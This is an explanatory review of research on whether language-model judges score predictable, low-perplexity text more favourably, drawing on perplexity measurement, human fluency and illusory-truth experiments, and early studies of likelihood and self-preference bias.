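# Do Language Models Judge Predictable Text More Favourably? Perplexity and Fluency Effects in Model Judgments

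## Perplexity, model judges and the hypothesis

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers also use these models as judges, to score an essay, a summary or a chatbot's answer, or to pick the better of two answers. Researchers rank systems by these verdicts and companies train new models on them, because human graders are slow and expensive. One hypothesis is that model judges favour text they find predictable, beyond what its quality warrants. The idea has a parallel in psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to like and believe what they can take in easily. If the hypothesis holds, a correct answer in unusual wording can lose to a blander one, and models trained on the verdicts will learn to write blandly.

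### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, given the words "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, a researcher feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it.

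Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of a text of *n* tokens:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

No term in the sum can be above zero, so a longer text nearly always has a lower log-likelihood. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens, and then undoes the logarithm:

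$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their product is 0.0625. The natural logarithm of that is −2.77, or an average of −0.92 per token. Reversing the sign and exponentiating gives a perplexity of 2.52. If a rarer word with a probability of 0.05 replaces the middle token and the other two probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.0125 and the perplexity rises to 4.31, an increase of 71 per cent. In a text of a hundred tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity by less than 2 per cent.

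A perplexity of 2.52 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text the model predicted with certainty. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) give this explanation in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* and warn that a model can be very certain of its next token and still be producing something false.

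### Whose perplexity, and given what

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, so the same essay can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another.

The hypothesis concerns how predictable a text is to the judge, so the natural measure is the judge's own perplexity, but outsiders often cannot compute this for closed commercial models. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, computed perplexity under the other judges they studied but had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, included GPT-3.5 by using likelihoods from Meta's Llama2-13B instead. These likelihoods reflect how predictable a text is to language models in general and miss whatever is familiar to GPT-3.5 alone, which would matter most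 for explaining self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output.

Perplexities from different models are also hard to compare, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and models split text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* reports, from an analysis of 19 models, that differences in tokenisation alone can shift measured perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. Comparing two texts under one model largely avoids this problem, at least when both are in the same language.

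Perplexity also depends on what the model reads before the text. A text is unlikely to open with "Canberra", but the word is close to certain after a question about the capital of Australia. Context within the text matters too. In an example from Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide for programmers, the perplexity of one test text under the older model GPT-2 falls from 19.44 to 16.44 only because each prediction can use more of the preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that many English texts keep becoming more predictable as the context grows to about 10,000 characters.

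Wataoka's team and Ohi's both measured the probability of an answer given its input. This matches the judge's situation, since the judge also sees the question. But it makes predictability harder to separate from quality, because an answer is more probable when it addresses the question and gets the facts right. Perplexity measured without the question leaves out most of this effect and mainly reflects how common the wording and subject are.

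Answer length can distort the measured preference for predictable text in either direction. Ohi and colleagues used the sum of log-probabilities, which makes a long answer count as unlikely however smooth its prose. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, note from earlier work that judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. A study that uses the sum may therefore understate a preference for predictable wording, because the long answers that judges tend to favour count as unlikely. Averaging over tokens does not completely remove the effect of length. Later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict, so long texts may have somewhat lower perplexity, and a preference for length could then look like a preference for predictability.

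### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge is usually an ordinary chat model prompted with instructions, the question, one or more answers and the criteria. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single text, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and accuracy. In pairwise judging, it compares two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes adding a reference answer to the prompt for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Reward models also evaluate text, but *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that they learn a scoring function and its criteria from training data, rather than taking the criteria from a prompt, and usually give no explanation.

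Many developers give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a description of what each score means. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes a system in which the judge makes one judgment per criterion for a single text and two per criterion when it compares a pair. Xu and colleagues tested six open models and found that just reordering a rubric's score descriptions changed which answer came top on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. An experiment on predictability has to control for such effects.

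However a developer sets up the prompt, the verdict is itself a prediction. The judge has to produce a token such as "A", "B" or "4", and it gives each of these a probability. Wataoka and colleagues had their judges explain themselves first and then state a choice, and at that point they read off the probabilities of the two letters:

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

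They then swapped the two answers and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The pointwise equivalent, which Ohi and colleagues used, weights each possible score by its probability and takes the mean. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the mean is 4.4, whereas the most likely token gives 4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, and taking the most likely token produced many ties. The mean is also useful for research on predictability, since a change of wording may shift the probabilities slightly without changing which token is most likely.

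A model judge assigns one probability to the answer under review and another to the verdict "A". The same network computes both, but the calculation does not itself make the verdict depend on the answer's probability. The hypothesis is that training has linked the two. Ohi and colleagues think a link plausible because models learn by maximising the likelihood of their training text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text tends to come from domains the judge has seen little of and does not fully understand. Both arguments make the link worth testing, but only experiments can show whether it exists.

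### Three different claims

The statement that judges prefer predictable text can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

It can mean simply that scores and predictability are correlated. Tutone and colleagues found such a correlation when they had one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rate 200 short stories on 11 qualities ranging from fluency to surprise. People had posted half of the stories to an internet forum, and five recent models had written the rest. Scores for all 11 qualities correlated negatively with perplexity under the judge, meaning that more predictable stories tended to get higher marks, even for originality.

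It can also mean that judges follow predictability more than people do. Ohi and colleagues call this likelihood bias, where a judge overrates likely text and underrates unlikely text compared with human scores. They measure it by subtracting the human score from the model's score and correlating the difference with log-likelihood. The story experiment allows a rougher comparison. Its human raters also favoured predictable stories, but only slightly. The strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness.

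Each story had about 2.2 human ratings on average, and the noise in so few ratings weakens any correlation with them. If people and the judge responded to quality in the same way and better stories were more predictable, the noisier human ratings would still correlate less strongly with perplexity, and subtracting them from the judge's scores would leave a difference that rises with likelihood. Tutone and colleagues also took the perplexities for the human comparison from a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. A gap between judge and humans is therefore stronger evidence that the judge favours predictable text when a study has many raters per text and uses one measure of predictability throughout.

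The still stronger causal claim is that making a text more predictable, while changing nothing else, raises its score. Testing this requires an intervention on either the text or the model's familiarity with it, but writers on the subject often use causal language without one. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of their judges followed perplexity more closely than human voters did, and that for most of them it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. They took this to suggest that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity". Their data are compatible with that, but equally compatible with judges responding to something else that correlates with low perplexity. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call a related result on model families descriptive rather than causal.

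### What else could produce the correlation

A small diagram shows the difficulty. Each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

```
      real quality, shared style, topic
            |                    |
            v                    v
     predictability - - ? - -> judge's score
```

The relationships shown by the solid arrows are enough to make predictability and scores correlate. The dashed arrow represents the causal claim, and the correlation would look much the same whether or not that claim is true. Statisticians call a factor in the top line a confounder.

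Answer quality is the obvious confounder. Competent answers stay on the question, use standard terms and contain few mistakes, which makes them easier to predict, so even a perfectly fair judge would give predictable answers higher scores. Quality can also look like bias in studies of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave to others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Once the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that could barely tell good texts from bad, no positive self-preference remained.

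Shared style is a different explanation. A judge may reward a layout or tone that its training associated with good answers. Models with similar training write in the same style, so their answers have low perplexity under the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, lists shared writing styles, reasoning patterns and ideas of a good answer as possible reasons why judges favour their own model family. If the judge is responding to style, making a text more predictable in some other way would not raise its score.

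The stories show how pooling texts from different kinds of author can affect a correlation. The judge gave the AI-written stories an average of 5.00 out of 5 for fluency and the human ones 4.43, while human raters gave them 3.63 and 3.44, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI stories are probably also more predictable, and if so, pooling the two groups produces a negative correlation between perplexity and the judge's scores, whatever the judge is responding to. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weakly positive, although nearly every score was at the maximum, which left little variation to explain. Among the human stories it stayed negative, so authorship probably accounts for only part of the pooled result.

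Topic can mislead as well. Answers to familiar questions are easier to predict and also more often right. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out the corresponding problem for grammar. In their account the probability of a sentence *s* depends both on its message *m* and on whether the writer expressed that message grammatically (*g*):

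$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

"He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because people write about a "he" far more often than about someone named Cordelia. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", which Hu and colleagues attribute to how rarely people write about more than one moon. When they pooled unrelated sentences, probability distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. No version of the measure scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they compared pairs of sentences with nearly the same message, the grammatical sentence was more probable about 80 per cent of the time.

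Research on judges can use the same remedy, which is to write one answer in two ways and see whether the score follows the perplexity. Ohi and colleagues point out that word order and sentence structure can change a text's likelihood while its meaning stays the same, which makes such pairs possible. The pairs never isolate perplexity completely, because any rewording changes the message slightly and may make the answer clearer or clumsier, so a difference in score may still reflect quality.

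### When predictable text deserves the higher score

Even if predictability were proven to raise a judge's ratings, that would not necessarily be a fault. Typing errors, broken grammar, garbled sentences and replies to the wrong question are rarer than competent prose, so they tend to get low probabilities, and a judge that marks down improbable text will catch many of them. Hu and colleagues found that the more a grammatical error lowered a sentence's probability under the model, the more it tended to lower human readers' ratings of the sentence. When a judge cannot check the facts, an answer's resemblance to the text that usually follows such a question is a reasonable guide to its quality.

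Predictability fails as a guide to quality when good text is uncommon, as with a correct answer to a question most people get wrong or a story that avoids the usual plot. In the story experiment, the judge's definition of originality was the statistical rarity of the approach, yet it still gave the more predictable stories higher marks for originality. This is less contradictory than it sounds because perplexity is an average over tokens, so a story with a strange plot can still be predictable by this measure if its sentences are plain. Ohi and colleagues reasoned that the harm from relying on predictability should depend on the criterion. Predictability is real evidence about fluency, but much weaker evidence about whether a sentence reports all the data its writer had to convey. A judge that relies on it to assess completeness will reward fluent sentences that leave data out.

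## People: what exposure and ease do to liking and belief

Psychologists tested how ease affects people's judgments long before anyone used a language model as a judge. They kept a word, face or claim the same, changed how often or how easily people took it in, and measured how much people liked or believed it. They found that ease can affect these judgments, but that the effect is small and depends on what people think the ease means.

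### Exposure and liking

The founding paper, Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), began with correlations between how common things are and how much people like them. Zajonc asked 100 students to pick the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". In all but 28 pairs, the word most students picked was also the more common one in print. For seven vegetables, liking had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the tonnage farms produced. Zajonc recognised that the direction of cause was unclear, since growers may plant many roses because people like them. Any correlation between perplexity and a judge's scores has the same ambiguity.

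To settle it, Zajonc controlled the exposure. Seventy-two students practised pronouncing invented seven-letter words that the experimenter called Turkish. Each student saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two five times, two twice and two once, for about two seconds at a time. Two more words appeared only at the end. The experimenter then said that the words were adjectives and asked the students to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. Some words sounded better than others, so Zajonc rotated the twelve words through every frequency, using different students each time, to keep that difference from being mistaken for an effect of exposure. All twelve words got higher ratings from students who had seen them at least five times than from students who had seen them twice or less, a result that would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

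Practice had also made the words easier to say, which might have been the real cause of the better ratings. A separate group rated how easy each word was to pronounce, and the easier words tended to have better ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which the students only looked at, and 11 of the 12 characters showed the effect. So did 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men. Only the photograph experiment asked students directly how much they might like what they saw, while the other two asked them to guess meanings.

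The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the second exposure to a word raised its rating far more than the twentieth. Zajonc was therefore not troubled when other researchers found no effect with ordinary English words, because ten more exposures barely change the rating of a word that someone has already seen a thousand times.

Zajonc stopped at 25 repetitions and left open whether liking would eventually fall. A later meta-analysis, which pooled results from 81 articles and fitted 268 curves, found that liking typically rises with exposure and then declines. The decline appeared with visual material, such as pictures, but not with sounds, and it depended on how long each exposure lasted. People can therefore prefer familiar things but grow bored with them after too much exposure, and a straight-line correlation will not show that decline.

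Zajonc suggested that exposure increases liking because new things provoke a mild alarm, which fades when nothing bad follows. He measured the skin conductance of 14 students, a sign of arousal, and found that their reaction to a word shrank over the first seven or eight showings and then levelled off. Other psychologists credit salience, arguing that repetition makes a thing stand out from its surroundings. A later explanation, the most relevant to model judges, holds that repetition makes a stimulus easier to process and that people mistake this ease for a merit of the stimulus.

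### Repetition and belief

Repetition also makes claims seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects. Few students were likely to know whether the statements were true. They rated how certain they were that each statement was true in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

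Researchers measure the truth effect, people's tendency to believe repeated statements more, in two ways. They compare a person's ratings of a statement at the first and second encounter, or ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, reviewed 51 studies and found a larger effect with the second method (0.53 standard deviations) than with the first (0.39). Possibly, a repeated statement gains most when it appears alongside a new one that is harder to process.

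Newer work has lowered the estimate slightly without removing the effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing, as happens when journals and authors prefer positive findings. Correcting for this gave an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Results varied a great deal between studies. Much depended on how participants first encountered the statements, including what they had to do with them and whether anything marked them as true or false.

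*Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026), a replication with a plan fixed in advance, found an even smaller effect. Its 296 participants gave new trivia statements an average truth rating of 2.80 and repeated ones 2.95. For conspiracy statements, the averages were 2.83 and 2.91. Both increases were statistically significant, but a shift of this size would rarely turn disbelief into belief. It could still decide a close comparison between two answers.

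### Ease without repetition

Repeating a claim does more than make it easier to process. Someone who has read the claim before may remember it, forget where it came from and mistake the memory for independent confirmation. To isolate the effect of ease, a researcher has to vary ease without repeating anything.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to vary how easy statements were to read. According to Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), this was the first test of the idea that repetition makes statements seem truer by making them easier to process. The 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". The statements appeared on a white background, either in highly visible blue or red or in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the highly visible statements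 true more often than chance, and the less visible ones at chance level. Since the colour of the text is unrelated to whether a statement is true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease affects judgments of truth even when exposure does not differ.

The effect was only 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of the usual effect of repetition. Either ease explains only part of the effect of repetition, or changing the colour makes reading only a little harder and a stronger change would have a larger effect. Comparing the two kinds of experiment cannot show which explanation is right unless they are matched for how much ease they produce.

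The effect of wording on belief is more relevant to the question about model judges, but the human evidence for it is weaker. Henderson describes an experiment in which people rated a concrete sentence, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", as more likely to be true than the more abstract "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". In two preregistered replications, Henderson and colleagues found much smaller differences, around a tenth of a standard deviation, and could not rule out that there was no difference. Detecting the effect of small wording changes on belief may therefore require large samples.

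### How ease becomes a verdict

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. In the standard account of how it affects judgment, repetition or clear print first speeds up some part of perceiving or understanding. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences*, argue that differences in speed at several stages merge into one overall feeling of ease. The person notices the feeling but usually not its cause, and attributes it to whatever they are judging. They then interpret it according to the question, reading ease as a sign of truth when asked whether a claim is true, or perhaps as a sign of beauty when asked about a picture. Schwarz (2020) lists popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty among the judgments that such feelings can affect.

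The misattribution is understandable because ease often has a relevant cause. A coherent argument is easier to follow, and readers are right to give it some credit for that. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to a feeling than to its source, so they give the same credit when the ease comes from repetition.

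Response times provide evidence of some of these steps. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), people read repeated questions faster, as the account predicts. The researchers modelled each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. Repetition biased people towards answering "true", and in an analysis that included reading time, it also sped up the build-up of evidence. The effect may therefore partly resemble a standing inclination to say yes and partly involve the content of the claim.

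The referential theory, which Ye and colleagues describe, offers another explanation for the second part. In this theory, a statement activates related ideas in memory, and repetition strengthens the links between them. The statement then seems true because it fits together with what the person knows. The theory predicts that repeating the same words in contradictory combinations should not make statements seem truer, even though each word has become easier to read. It does not require a feeling of ease, but it is compatible with the theory that does.

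The effect of ease also seems to depend on how easy something is relative to a standard, such as the items around it (Wänke and Hansen, 2015, *Relative Processing Fluency*). Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that a related photograph, say of a thermometer next to a claim about the metal inside it, can make the claim seem truer even though the photograph proves nothing. An unrelated photograph can make a claim seem falser. Both effects vanished when all the claims a person saw had related photographs, all had unrelated ones or all had none.

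### Discounting and reversal

If people treat ease as evidence, they should give it less weight once they know it comes from something irrelevant. Nathan Novemsky and colleagues tested this in 2007 with choices between products. People who read the descriptions in a hard-to-read font put off choosing more often than those who read them in a clear font. When the researchers pointed out that the font might be hard to read, readers no longer attributed the difficulty to the products, and the difference disappeared.

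Belief is harder to correct. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) review experiments in which researchers told participants about the illusory truth effect and urged them to resist it. The warnings reduced the effect modestly, but it remained significant. In another experiment, asking people to act as fact-checkers eliminated the effect, but only for statements they knew something about. People without the relevant knowledge may accept that ease is a bad guide to truth but have no better one.

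A lower rating after a warning does not by itself show discounting, because the warning may have made people sceptical of everything. The experiments in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) separate the two possibilities. Warnings mainly reduced the extra credibility that came from repetition, whereas surrounding the critical statements with obviously true ones raised the credibility of new and repeated statements alike.

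The strongest evidence that people interpret ease comes from experiments, published by Christian Unkelbach in 2007, that reversed its usual meaning. Participants first judged statements with feedback, and the easily processed ones were mostly false. Afterwards they tended to judge easy statements false. They had learned what ease predicted in that setting and applied the lesson, which a fixed liking for ease cannot explain.

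### Why relying on ease can be reasonable

That finding also suggests where the usual association comes from. If people meet true statements more often than false ones, ease is evidence of truth. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true, and that a person has met 30 per cent of the true ones but only 10 per cent of the false ones. Of the 20 familiar claims, 15 are true (75 per cent). Of the 80 unfamiliar ones, 35 are true (44 per cent). Someone with no other information should believe the familiar claims more readily, though a quarter of them are false. If the two rates of exposure were reversed, only a quarter of the familiar claims would be true, and anyone who favoured them would usually be wrong.

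*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that repetition should raise belief when the source usually tells the truth, but not when the source is unreliable. It tests this on 4,947 people, who saw statements that were either mostly true or mostly false. The illusory truth effect was substantially smaller when most statements were false. Most participants in that condition did not show the effect at all, and some lowered their belief in statements they had seen before.

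This argument defends a general habit of treating ease as a sign of truth, but the habit can still fail where the two are not linked. For example, a statement printed in blue is no more likely to be true than one printed in yellow. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that language models have broken one link between ease and truth, because polished prose no longer takes education and effort. In their study of 81 readers, polished but fabricated summaries got an average rating of 6.28 and accurate ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result shows that readers could not tell the two apart from the prose alone, but not that fluency caused their trust, since both kinds of summary were fluent.

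Even if ease encourages quick acceptance, difficulty does not seem to make people reason better. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that when puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were printed in hard-to-read type, students solved more of them. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that hard-to-read type slowed readers slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. So even if hard text seems less true, there is little reason to expect that readers check it more carefully.

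### From reading ease to perplexity

Reading times connect a reader's fluency to a model's perplexity. Linguists call the negative log-probability of a word its surprisal, so the logarithm of a text's perplexity is its average surprisal. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy compared surprisal under a language model with two large sets of human reading times in 2013. They found that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, across a millionfold range of probabilities. If *a* is a reader's basic time per word and *b* the extra time per unit of surprisal, the average time over a text is:

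$$\text{average time per word} = a + b \cdot \text{average surprisal} = a + b \ln(\text{perplexity})$$

The second step treats each word as one token. By this formula, a rise in perplexity from 10 to 20 slows a reader as much as a rise from 50 to 100. People therefore read text with low perplexity faster, on average, which is the best reason to expect human fluency effects to have a counterpart in perplexity.

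Surprisal predicts human reading times imperfectly, and Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from larger models predicts them less well than surprisal from smaller ones. Large models are trained on so much text that they can predict names and rare words that still slow people down. A judge model's own perplexity may therefore be a poor measure of how easy a text is for people to read. Reading time also leaves out some of the effort of understanding, since people may read a dense argument in plain words quickly and still find it hard to follow.

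People rate machine-written text more highly as it becomes more probable, but only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Hugh Zhang, Daphne Ippolito and two colleagues had people rate passages to which a language model assigned different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability at first, because very improbable text tends to be incoherent. They then fell, because the most probable passages are often dull or repetitive, sometimes repeating in a loop. The researchers call this the likelihood trap.

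The curve resembles the rise and fall of liking under repeated exposure, but the causes may have little in common. The exposure experiments showed people the same stimulus repeatedly, whereas here the texts differ, and a passage that repeats one sentence five times is worse writing. If human ratings fall at very low perplexity while a model judge's ratings keep rising, the two will disagree most about the most predictable text. A test of model judges that used only competent answers of middling predictability could miss this difference entirely.

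Human ratings are also an awkward baseline because people who score model output may mistake fluent writing for accurate writing, as Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 had used ratings of this kind to assess whether answers were correct and complete. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and checking each one. Subtracting human scores from a judge's, as Ohi and colleagues did, hides any bias the two share, so a judge that overrated fluent text as much as people do would appear unbiased. Comparing the judge's scores with the facts avoids this problem where the right answer is known.

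### What a fluency experiment on a model would need

A comparable experiment on a model judge would keep each claim's content fixed and vary how predictable its wording is to the judge. The researcher could use claims of known truth, half of them false. As in Zajonc's rotation, every claim should appear in both a predictable and an unpredictable version, so that differences in plausibility between claims cancel out. The researcher should then measure the judge's perplexity to confirm that the versions differ in predictability, just as Reber and Schwarz needed colours that differed in visibility.

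Rewording a claim to change its predictability is never quite neutral, and the other methods have problems too. Showing the claim earlier in the prompt keeps its wording the same, but the judge may treat the repetition as a second source, which makes repetition experiments on models harder to interpret. Training the model further on the exact text keeps the prompt the same, but may also teach the model that the claim is true. None of these methods isolates ease of processing as well as changing the print colour does in studies of people, so agreement between two or three of them would be stronger evidence than a large effect from one.

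Human fluency effects can disappear when people judge an item with nothing to compare it to, so researchers should test the model judge on both single texts and pairs. A preference that appeared only in pairs would have different practical consequences from one that also changed single scores.

A researcher could test for discounting by telling the judge why some texts are familiar, for instance that someone chose at random which claims to repeat. If the judge discounts familiarity, the gap between its scores for the predictable and unpredictable versions should narrow. A drop in all scores would show only that the notice had made the judge stricter. The researcher could then run a reversal test, first showing the judge examples where the predictable answers are wrong. If its preference then reversed on new claims, the judge would be using predictability as a cue whose meaning it can learn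 from context. If its preference didn't change, it would look more like a fixed association from training.

We can test a model for these effects without assuming that it feels anything. Psychologists need the feeling of ease to explain how people misjudge its source, but they observe only conditions, response times and ratings. An experimenter can likewise set the conditions for a model and record its scores, and can also compute how predictable each text was to the model.

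## The first measurements: rated sentences and Chatbot Arena answers

In February 2024, Ohi and colleagues reported that two model judges overrated likely sentences compared with people. That October, Wataoka and colleagues reported a similar pattern in choices between chatbot answers and proposed it as the cause of self-preference. Both groups had models judge texts that people had already judged, then checked whether the models favoured predictable text more than people did. Neither group reworded or repeated texts, as psychologists do when they study fluency.

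The judges in both studies are now old. Ohi's team used GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, and Wataoka's main experiment used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models from early 2023. Biases can differ greatly between models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias towards long answers below 0.011 for all 21 of the newer judges it covers, whereas work from 2023 had reported effects of 20 to 40 per cent. A preference for predictable text may have shrunk too, so the effect sizes reported in 2024 are a poor guide to current judges.

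### Measuring likelihood bias in rated sentences

Ohi and colleagues used texts from two tasks that people had scored on several criteria separately. In data-to-text, a system turns database entries into English. People had scored 2,846 of the resulting texts from 0 to 100 for text structure, relevance, fluency, correctness and coverage of the data. In grammar correction, a system repairs a faulty sentence. People had scored 4,221 repaired sentences from 0 to 4 for grammar and fluency. Ohi's team tested the judges on a fifth of each set and kept the rest as a source of examples. Every prompt included eight scored examples, chosen at random, to steady the judge's scores.

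They then computed two numbers for each text *t* and correlated them:

$$\text{Likelihood Score: } LS(t) = \log P(\text{output} \mid \text{input, task description})$$

$$\text{Unfairness Score: } US(t) = \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}$$

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho(LS, US)$$

They rescaled the two sets of scores to the same mean and range before subtracting. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two measures order the texts. A BiasScore of 1 would mean that the judge's generosity always rises with likelihood, zero would mean no relationship, and a negative score would mean that the judge favours unlikely text.

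One output in the data-to-text set was "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", from a database entry giving the city of MotorSport_Vision. It ranked 541st out of 568 test sentences for likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100, while Llama2-13B gave it 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 37 out of 100. Many cases like this, where the judge is much harsher than people on a very unlikely sentence, produce a positive BiasScore. But the judge was not clearly wrong here. Ohi and colleagues think people deducted marks for the space in "Motor sport", but the sentence also breaks up a name into a phrase that makes little sense. BiasScore counts any departure from the human mark as the judge's error.

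For all criteria combined, the BiasScore on data-to-text was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama2-13B, and on grammar correction it was 0.43 and 0.21. These correlations are modest, though with hundreds of test sentences, chance would rarely produce even the smallest of them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so likelihood accounted for 3 to 18 per cent of the variation in the ranked differences. Ohi and colleagues call the bias "strong" in the conclusion of their English paper, but in the Japanese version, *大規模言語モデルにおける評価バイアスの尤度に基づく緩和* (2024), they describe a correlation of 0.20 as weak.

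The bias also varied with the criterion. On data-to-text, GPT-3.5 had a BiasScore of 0.43 for relevance (whether the sentence keeps to the input) but only 0.26 for fluency. Llama2-13B had 0.28 for relevance and 0.20 for fluency. This fits the expectation of Ohi and colleagues that the harm would depend on the criterion. Human fluency ratings should also rise with likelihood, so subtracting them from the judge's ratings removes much of the judge's tendency to rate likely text higher. Human relevance ratings should follow likelihood less closely, so subtracting them removes less of that tendency.

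The grammar task fits this explanation less well. Grammar is a property of the sentence alone, yet GPT-3.5 had its highest BiasScore (0.46) on grammar. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different texts and different human raters, but it suggests that the type of criterion explains only part of the variation.

### What else the BiasScore picks up

The Likelihood Score is a sum over tokens, so it depends heavily on length. A sentence of 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 scores −10. A sentence of 30 tokens with an average of −0.5 is more predictable per token but scores lower, at −15. In data-to-text, length mostly reflects how many facts the system had to express. A judge that rated sentences with many facts lower than people did would have a positive BiasScore even if wording had no effect on its ratings.

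In grammar correction, the model computes the probability of the corrected sentence after reading the faulty one, and words it has just read are easy to predict. A correction that changes little may therefore get a high probability even if it leaves mistakes in place. If a judge misses those mistakes more often than people do, that alone will make it overrate high-probability sentences.

The rescaling can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Ohi and colleagues matched the means and ranges of the judge's and the human scores, but not their spread within the range. Suppose the judge's scores and the human scores correlate equally with likelihood, at 0.4, and also correlate at 0.4 with each other. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, the difference between the two sets of scores still correlates with likelihood at about 0.14. A mismatch of this size could account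 for most of Llama2-13B's 0.17 on data-to-text but not for GPT-3.5's 0.38. If the human scores were more spread out, the mismatch would instead hide some of the bias.

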